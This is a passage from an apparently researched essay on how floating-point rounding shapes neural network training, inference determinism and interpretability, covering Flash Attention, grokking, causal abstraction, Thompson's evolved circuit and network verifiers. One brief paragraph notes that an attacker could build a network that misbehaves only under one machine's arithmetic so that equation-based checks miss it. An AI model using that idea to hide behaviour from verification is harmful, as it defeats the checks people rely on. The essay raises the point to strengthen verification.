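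During backpropagation, Flash Attention multiplies each token's outputs by their gradients and adds up the products. In the affected features the gradients also tended to be negative, so the negative errors made this total too large. If e_T is the resulting error for token T, the error in the gradient of the weights that help score the tokens is, apart from its sign,

α Σ_T e_T R_T,

where α is a constant and R_T is a matrix that depends on the token.

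Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, and a million of them would typically add up to only about a thousand times the size of one. Here, the matrices R_T were very similar across tokens and training steps, and the running total of e_T stayed positive over the hundred steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the failure. The errors therefore kept moving the weights in the same direction, until the weights and activations grew so large that the loss exploded.

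Qiu and Yao's remedy applies only when scores tie for the largest. It changes the number subtracted from all the scores so that every weight is below 1. This leaves the softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic, but the products usually have extra digits, which removes the consistent bias. With this change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion, and a larger version trained for 100,000. Because the remedy changes only the rounding, these results strongly support their explanation.

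They found consistent results on two NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei, but they studied only one kind of failure in GPT-2. Other models or formats may fail for different reasons.

### The slope of ReLU at zero

Rounding can also make training depend on the slope chosen for ReLU at zero. ReLU has a corner there, so its slope could reasonably be any number from 0 to 1. PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. The choice can matter only when a unit's input is exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, with random starting weights and a random step size, the probability that it ever affects training is zero.

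Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and batches, setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In float32, the copies stayed identical until step 65, when a unit's input was exactly zero, and then diverged, which did not happen in float64. When float32 numbers nearly cancel, the result can take only a limited number of evenly spaced values, including zero, so exact zeros come up much more often than in exact arithmetic.

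They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient on any MNIST batch.

| Format | Sets of weights affected | Batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 100% | 0.05% |
| float32 | 40% | 0.0002% |
| float64 | 0% | 0% |

Few batches were affected, but in float32 the median change in their gradients was 25 times the size of the original gradient. On ImageNet, changing the slope from 0 to 1 lowered the test accuracy of ResNet50, a larger convolutional network, from about 75% to 63% in one run and 55% in another. Batch normalisation removed the effect in VGG11, and Adam reduced it. With the usual slope of 0, precision made almost no difference to VGG11's accuracy.

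### How much a finished model's output varies

Rounding can still change what a language model writes after training. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. When the temperature setting is zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The company requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

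Thinking Machines found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A common explanation is that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual calculations in a language model give identical bits when repeated on identical data. When the company fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers to the same prompt were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

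Some changes of batch size have no effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), several batch sizes can share the same order of addition, and the number format generally matters more than the batch size.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows how much the results of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across these combinations on two sets of mathematics problems.

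| Standard deviation | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500 (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Answer length on MATH500 (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

On MATH500, the settings produced different text for over 90% of problems in bfloat16 and 2.2% in float32. Accuracy varies less than the text because different wording can lead to the same answer. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

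The differences begin where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case, a run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while another run gave "know" the higher probability. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single switch can change the rest of the answer. This model reasons at length before answering, so it has many chances to switch. The scores of two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24.

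Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the text and another updates the weights. The two programs round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, as did correcting for the difference in probabilities.

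### The search for large networks that compute with rounding

In all these cases rounding disturbs a large network, but nothing suggests that the network has learned to use it. A search of research preprints found no large network that computes with rounding as Foerster's and Murphy's small ones do. The search did not cover forums, blogs or news, where someone may have described such a case.

The closest result comes from *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026), which changed the input to Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps, using float32. Most steps left the model's final internal representation exactly the same and a few made it jump, producing a staircase like the one from adding and subtracting a large constant. But the jumps were small and mattered mainly when two tokens were nearly tied, and Islam and colleagues treat them as instability.

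A network that relied heavily on bfloat16 rounding should perform much worse in float32. Yuan and colleagues recommend float32 for reliable benchmark scores, which suggests that their models did not lose accuracy in it. A small contribution from rounding would be harder to notice, and they did not design their experiments to look for one.

People can also deliberately build in such behaviour. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an attacker could design a network to misbehave only under a particular machine's arithmetic, so that checks based on the network's equations would miss the problem.

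## Whether such mechanisms are specific to an implementation

An attacker can deliberately make a network depend on one machine's arithmetic. Foerster's network came to depend on it through training, and in the grokking experiments the arithmetic affected what the networks learned. Whether the arithmetic is then part of the network's mechanism depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined, but two kinds of test can settle the factual part of the question.

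### Two tests

In a frozen-weights test, the experimenter keeps the trained weights, changes one numerical setting and checks whether the outputs change. The setting might be the treatment of subnormals, the number format, the order of addition or the kernel (the low-level routine for an operation such as matrix multiplication). In a retraining test, the experimenter keeps the data, starting weights and training procedure, changes one setting and compares what the network learns.

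Almost any change of arithmetic alters some final digits, so the size and direction of the effect matter. Multiplying out Murphy's networks barely affected the identity network but reduced the grad1 network's MNIST accuracy by more than half. With more digits, a network that uses rounding to compute should do worse, while one that rounding only makes less accurate should do as well or better.

Moving a network to a wider format is a cleaner test than moving it to a narrower one. Float32 can store every float16 weight exactly, but converting float32 weights to float16 rounds them, so the weights are no longer held fixed.

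An even cleaner test is possible for underflow. In the code that OpenAI published, one variable holds the constant 2¹²⁵. Replacing it with 2⁶⁰ would leave the equations unchanged. It would also leave ordinary rounding unchanged, because multiplying by a power of two alters only the exponent. But the hidden values would then be around 10⁻¹⁸, far above the range where float32 underflows, so any loss of accuracy would come only from the absence of underflow. The test takes one edit and no retraining, and OpenAI did not report it.

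| Mechanism | Same weights, different arithmetic | Same training, different arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Underflow in Foerster's network | Not reported; should become linear | Not reported |
| Rounding in Murphy's grad1 network | MNIST accuracy falls from 97.29% to 39.19% when multiplied out | Not reported; grad1 is almost a straight line in float32 |
| Softmax collapse | No effect, because the loss no longer runs | Learning stops earlier in float16 and later in float64 |
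| Late slingshots | No effect, for the same reason | Disappear when the loss uses float64 |

The frozen-weights result for Foerster's network is predictable without a measurement, because the network's equations describe a single linear layer, which has no dead zone.

Softmax collapse is different because it happens in the loss, and a finished classifier has no loss. It only has to find its largest logit. A network that stopped learning in float32 would therefore give nearly the same answers in float64, including the wrong ones. (A transformer still computes softmaxes inside its attention layers, so rounding there can affect a finished model.)

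### What rounding leaves in the weights

A little evidence suggests that rounding does not decide which method a network learns for modular addition, even if it decides whether the network learns the task at all.

Nanda and colleagues had worked out how their transformers, trained with weight decay, add numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, all multiples of 2π/113. It combines these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and gives each possible answer c a logit made up of terms like

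cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer, so adding terms with different frequencies makes that answer stand out. In the weights, this method appears as a few strong frequencies among many weak ones.

Prieto and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a network that had grokked without weight decay, trained with StableMax to avoid collapse. A few frequencies again dominated its output layer. Nanda and colleagues had described a "clean-up" phase in which weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers, but this result suggests that the pattern can form without weight decay. If both networks use the same method, rounding determines whether training reaches that method, but the method does not need rounding to work.

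Prieto and colleagues call these results "very superficial", which is fair because a pattern in one layer does not show that the other layers carry out the trigonometry. They also mention a dispute over related algebraic problems, in which two groups attributed different algorithms to networks that had learned the same tasks.

Networks trained with a rewritten log-softmax kept learning after the loss reached zero. They did better on grokking tasks than networks trained with PyTorch's official version, though they eventually stopped learning too. Knowing that a network uses a float32 softmax is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training, which also depends on how the software computes the gradient. A frozen-weights test can't detect this difference, because a finished network doesn't compute gradients.

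### Is the mechanism in the implementation?

Foerster's network is the best example for the view that the true mechanism lies in the implementation. Its nonlinearity comes from an option that TensorFlow's developers chose when they compiled the library's operations, so it doesn't appear in the network's equations or source code. The same file and weights could compute a different function on a differently compiled TensorFlow. If explaining a result means finding what would change it, the explanation has to include the compiler option.

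The opposing view is that people have written down the wrong algorithm by leaving out the dead-zone function φ. Once φ is in the equations, any machine can run the network. A float64 processor could do it with an explicit comparison, and a person could do it by hand. Flush to zero is then just one way of computing φ. Philosophers call this multiple realisability: different physical systems can carry out the same computation. Similarly, people don't consider ReLU specific to a particular chip just because a circuit has to compare a number with zero.

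Floating-point arithmetic also has an exact mathematical definition, which chips of quite different designs follow. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, notes that a computer is made of processors, which are made of smaller units, down to logic gates. At each level, one can ask what the system computes, what algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is implemented. On this view, the way an adder handles small numbers is also part of an algorithm, though a more detailed one.

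### Where the rewritten equations stop working

The second view works well for Foerster's network, but adding φ to the equations is less simple than it sounds. The corrected equations apply φ at several steps but not inside the matrix multiplications, so they depend on which company's software performs each step. They are still short, and they hold for every input and every setting of the weights.

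The order of addition is a harder problem. On a machine that flushes every subnormal result to zero, OpenAI's sum of 2.5 min, −1.6 min and min, where min is the smallest normal number, has three possible answers, depending on which two numbers are added first.

| Added first | Intermediate result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 min and −1.6 min | 0.9 min, flushed to 0 | min |
| −1.6 min and min | −0.6 min, flushed to 0 | 2.5 min |
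| 2.5 min and min | 3.5 min | 1.9 min |

The exact sum is 1.9 min in all three cases, so no activation function applied to the sum could produce all three results. A correct description must list the individual products and the order in which the machine adds them. Foerster's network largely avoids this problem because its matrix library keeps subnormals, and additions with subnormal results are exact.

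A full description of a layer with 512 products per output would specify the order of the 511 additions for each output. On a server, that order can change with the number of other users. Park and colleagues prove that networks can represent any function under any fixed order, but the weights in their four-layer construction depend on the order. If the order varied from run to run, the weights might not define a single function, in which case no formula could describe what the machine computes.

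Even so, no deterministic digital computer can be a counterexample to the second view, since another computer can always imitate it bit for bit. But some descriptions are more useful than others. A one-line function that works for all weights explains a network, whereas a list of every addition in one version of one library is closer to a copy of the machine. By this standard, Foerster's dead zone and Murphy's zig-zag look like misdescribed algorithms, while a network that depended on the order of its additions would be tied much more closely to its implementation.

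If a programmer writes φ into Foerster's network as an ordinary activation function, the outputs can stay the same, but the network may train differently. Automatic differentiation now uses a slope of 0 inside the dead zone, where it previously used 1, so backpropagation would follow a different gradient and could learn different weights. Evolution strategies would not be affected, because they use only the outputs.

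### What Marr thought about the levels

*From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper (Marr, 1976), separates the algorithm from the hardware less cleanly than Marr's cash register example may suggest. It lists four "nearly independent" levels, with a level of mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, between the algorithm and the basic components. An adder that drops small results fits at this level.

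Marr wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform, a step-by-step numerical method, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use a parallel optical method. Both compute the same transform. Foerster's result fits this account because the search found weights that use the dead zone in the machine's additions. The algorithm suits the mechanism, but one can still describe it without mentioning the machine.

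He also thought that some phenomena need an explanation at the physical level. An after-image, the patch one sees after looking at a bright light, is explained mainly by biophysics, while the apparent flipping of the Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen in two orientations, is explained mainly by information processing. Softmax collapse is more like the after-image, because the 24 significant bits of float32, rather than anything about modular addition, explain why the correct class's gradient disappears at a margin of 16.6.

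*Marr's three levels*, a later philosophical re-evaluation, argues that the word "level" mixes up two distinctions, one between coarse and fine detail and the other between what a part does by itself and its role in a larger system. Flush to zero is a fine detail of addition in every network that uses it, but it acts as an activation function only in a network like Foerster's. Those who locate the mechanism in the implementation are therefore right about its level of detail, though its role supports those who want to rewrite the equations.

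### Causal abstraction

A more formal approach asks when a simple algorithm is a correct account of a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces a rule, for instance by fixing a hidden value at 3. Let M be the detailed model and M* the simple one. M* is an exact transformation of M if

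τ(result of M under intervention I) = result of M* under intervention ω(I)

for every intervention I under consideration. Here τ translates values from the detailed model to the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. A simple model therefore has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the system, not just its normal outputs. One of their examples is a computer's hardware acting on bits, with assembly code as the simpler model.

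For neural networks, they begin at a higher level, writing that "real-valued vectors, activation functions, and weight tensors" account for every aspect of a model's behaviour. This is nearly true of most networks but false of Foerster's. The theory doesn't need this assumption, because the detailed model can use floating-point numbers instead.

Interventions can also reveal differences that don't appear in a network's outputs. Suppose the two-layer network from the first section, with weights of 1/1024 and 1024, runs in float16 on two machines. Both flush subnormal results to zero, but only one also treats subnormal operands as zero. The machines give identical outputs for every network input. But if the hidden value is set by hand to 2⁻¹⁵, which is subnormal, the machine that flushes only results returns 1/32, and the other returns 0. A description of the dead zone that matches every output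 can therefore still be wrong about where the dead zone acts.

Researchers who use activation patching, a common way of studying networks, would not notice this difference. They replace a hidden value with the one the network computed for another input, and neither machine ever computes 2⁻¹⁵.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. The algorithm's causal model must match the system's, possibly after regrouping the system's variables. They say any precise claim about implementation must start with a "suitable mathematization" of the physical object. Much of the disagreement about Foerster's network concerns this step. The network implements a linear function if the mathematical model of the machine uses real numbers, but it implements the equations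 with φ if the model includes flush to zero.

The number format matters even in their own worked example, a small ReLU network that takes two pairs of symbols and classifies the pairs as alike if both match or neither does. When only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and this small positive number is the only sign that the pairs differ. (The weights of 0.99 must be negative for this to work, though the printed matrix lacks the minus signs.) In an 8-bit format with four significant bits, 0.99 rounds to 1, so the output is always zero and the network classifies every two pairs as alike.

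If an algorithm matches a system almost perfectly, then according to Geiger and colleagues the system strictly implements a variant that includes the exceptions, but the simpler algorithm may still explain it better. This is a good defence of using real-number equations for ordinary networks, because they are much simpler than the more accurate floating-point version and rarely predict a different answer. Foerster's network, however, relies on the exceptions to compute what the linear equations can't.

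Geiger and colleagues also describe a theorem that, under mild conditions, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task if one may regroup the variables in any way. Finding some algorithm that fits a network therefore proves little. One of the conditions is that each layer be roughly one-to-one, so that different inputs give different outputs. Rounding can break this condition, since a dead zone maps a whole interval to 0, so the theorem may not hold unchanged for floating-point networks.

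They conclude that a good explanation should also predict behavior on new inputs and the effects of further training. The equations with φ predict behavior on new inputs well, but predicting the effects of further training by backpropagation also requires knowing which slope the software uses.

### A circuit that depended on its silicon

The case that the mechanism lies in the implementation is stronger for a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other.

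This would have been easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated, so the cells had to produce much slower behaviour by feeding signals back to one another.

A genetic algorithm searched for the configuration, starting with 50 random ones. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two different tones, and scored the configuration by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each new generation kept the best configuration unchanged and filled the other 49 places by recombining and randomly mutating good ones. Earlier attempts had failed because they recorded only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, which did not reward small improvements. With the new score, the circuit worked without visible errors after about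 4,100 generations.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as possible constant without harming performance. Only 32 of the 100 had to remain free. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it, but holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

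Thompson then ran the equivalent of a frozen-weights test by loading the final configurations onto a different region of the same chip. The best one lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked over the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution, but made errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. The paper reports no test on a second chip, so its results show that the circuit depended on the region of silicon and on temperature, but only suggest that moving it to another chip would cause problems.

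Foerster's and Thompson's searches both scored runs on real hardware, so they could exploit effects that the designers had meant people to ignore. The usual diagram, of linear layers for Foerster's result and logic gates for Thompson's, is the wrong explanation of how each works.

The effects themselves differ. Silicon varies from place to place and with temperature, but two copies of a processor running the same operations in the same order give the same bits. Foerster's dead zone has exact edges and can be defined in one line. An algorithmic description of Thompson's circuit may exist, but nobody had one. Thompson could only list possible causes, and wrote that designing such a system on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon.

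Thompson planned to score each configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution could not rely on the peculiarities of one chip. Someone training a neural network with evolution strategies could likewise score each set of weights under several number formats, orders of addition and treatments of subnormals. This would remove much of the benefit that Foerster's network gets from being nonlinear, because with the same weights the network is linear on a machine that keeps subnormals.

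### Checks and proofs

Some methods for interpreting networks are more likely than others to miss the effects of rounding. Activation patching runs the network, so it includes these effects if the researcher uses the same arithmetic as the deployed network. Methods that multiply weight matrices together or reason from the network's equations assume exact arithmetic. Researchers can easily check such an analysis by comparing it with an actual run.

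| Check on a trained network | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights in float64 | Most dependence on rounding | Effects of rounding during training |
| Rescale the hidden values of linear or ReLU layers by a power of two | Underflow and overflow | Rounding at ordinary sizes, as in grad1 |
| Switch flush to zero on or off | Dependence on subnormals | Absorption |
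| Change the order of addition | Dependence on one kernel or batch size | Rounding of single operations |
| Count the subnormal hidden values | A possible dead zone | Values already flushed to zero, and whether the dead zone matters |

None of these requires retraining. The rescaling check misses grad1 because grad1's zig-zag repeats at every power of two, so multiplying the input by 2 just doubles the output.

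Effects on training take more computation to test, but a full retraining run is not always necessary. A program can count the training examples whose loss is exactly zero, as Prieto and colleagues did. If there are many, continuing from a saved copy of the network with only the loss computed in float64 would show whether rounding is impeding training. The copy should include the optimiser's running averages, since resetting them can change how training proceeds.

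A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of a network, such as robustness to small changes in the input. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the network a computer runs, which uses floating-point rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents search techniques that efficiently found counterexamples to the soundness of two verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* concludes that the full-precision model is the wrong one to verify.

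One solution is to prove a result for many kinds of arithmetic at once. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that replaces each number in its bounds with an interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and widens the terms of every sum to allow for other orders of addition. The result therefore holds for every rounding mode and order of addition. This takes twice the memory and more than twice as many operations, and the verifier can't use standard matrix libraries.

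The extra width of the bounds is small for ordinary networks, but it would be very large for Foerster's network if the proof had to cover machines both with and without flush to zero. Each hidden value inside the dead zone could then either stay as it is or become 0. A rough calculation at the network's starting weights puts the resulting uncertainty in each second-layer value at about 4 in rescaled units, while most of those values are smaller than 1, so the bounds would be correct but almost useless. A useful proof about this network therefore has to specify the arithmetic it covers, including which operations flush to zero.
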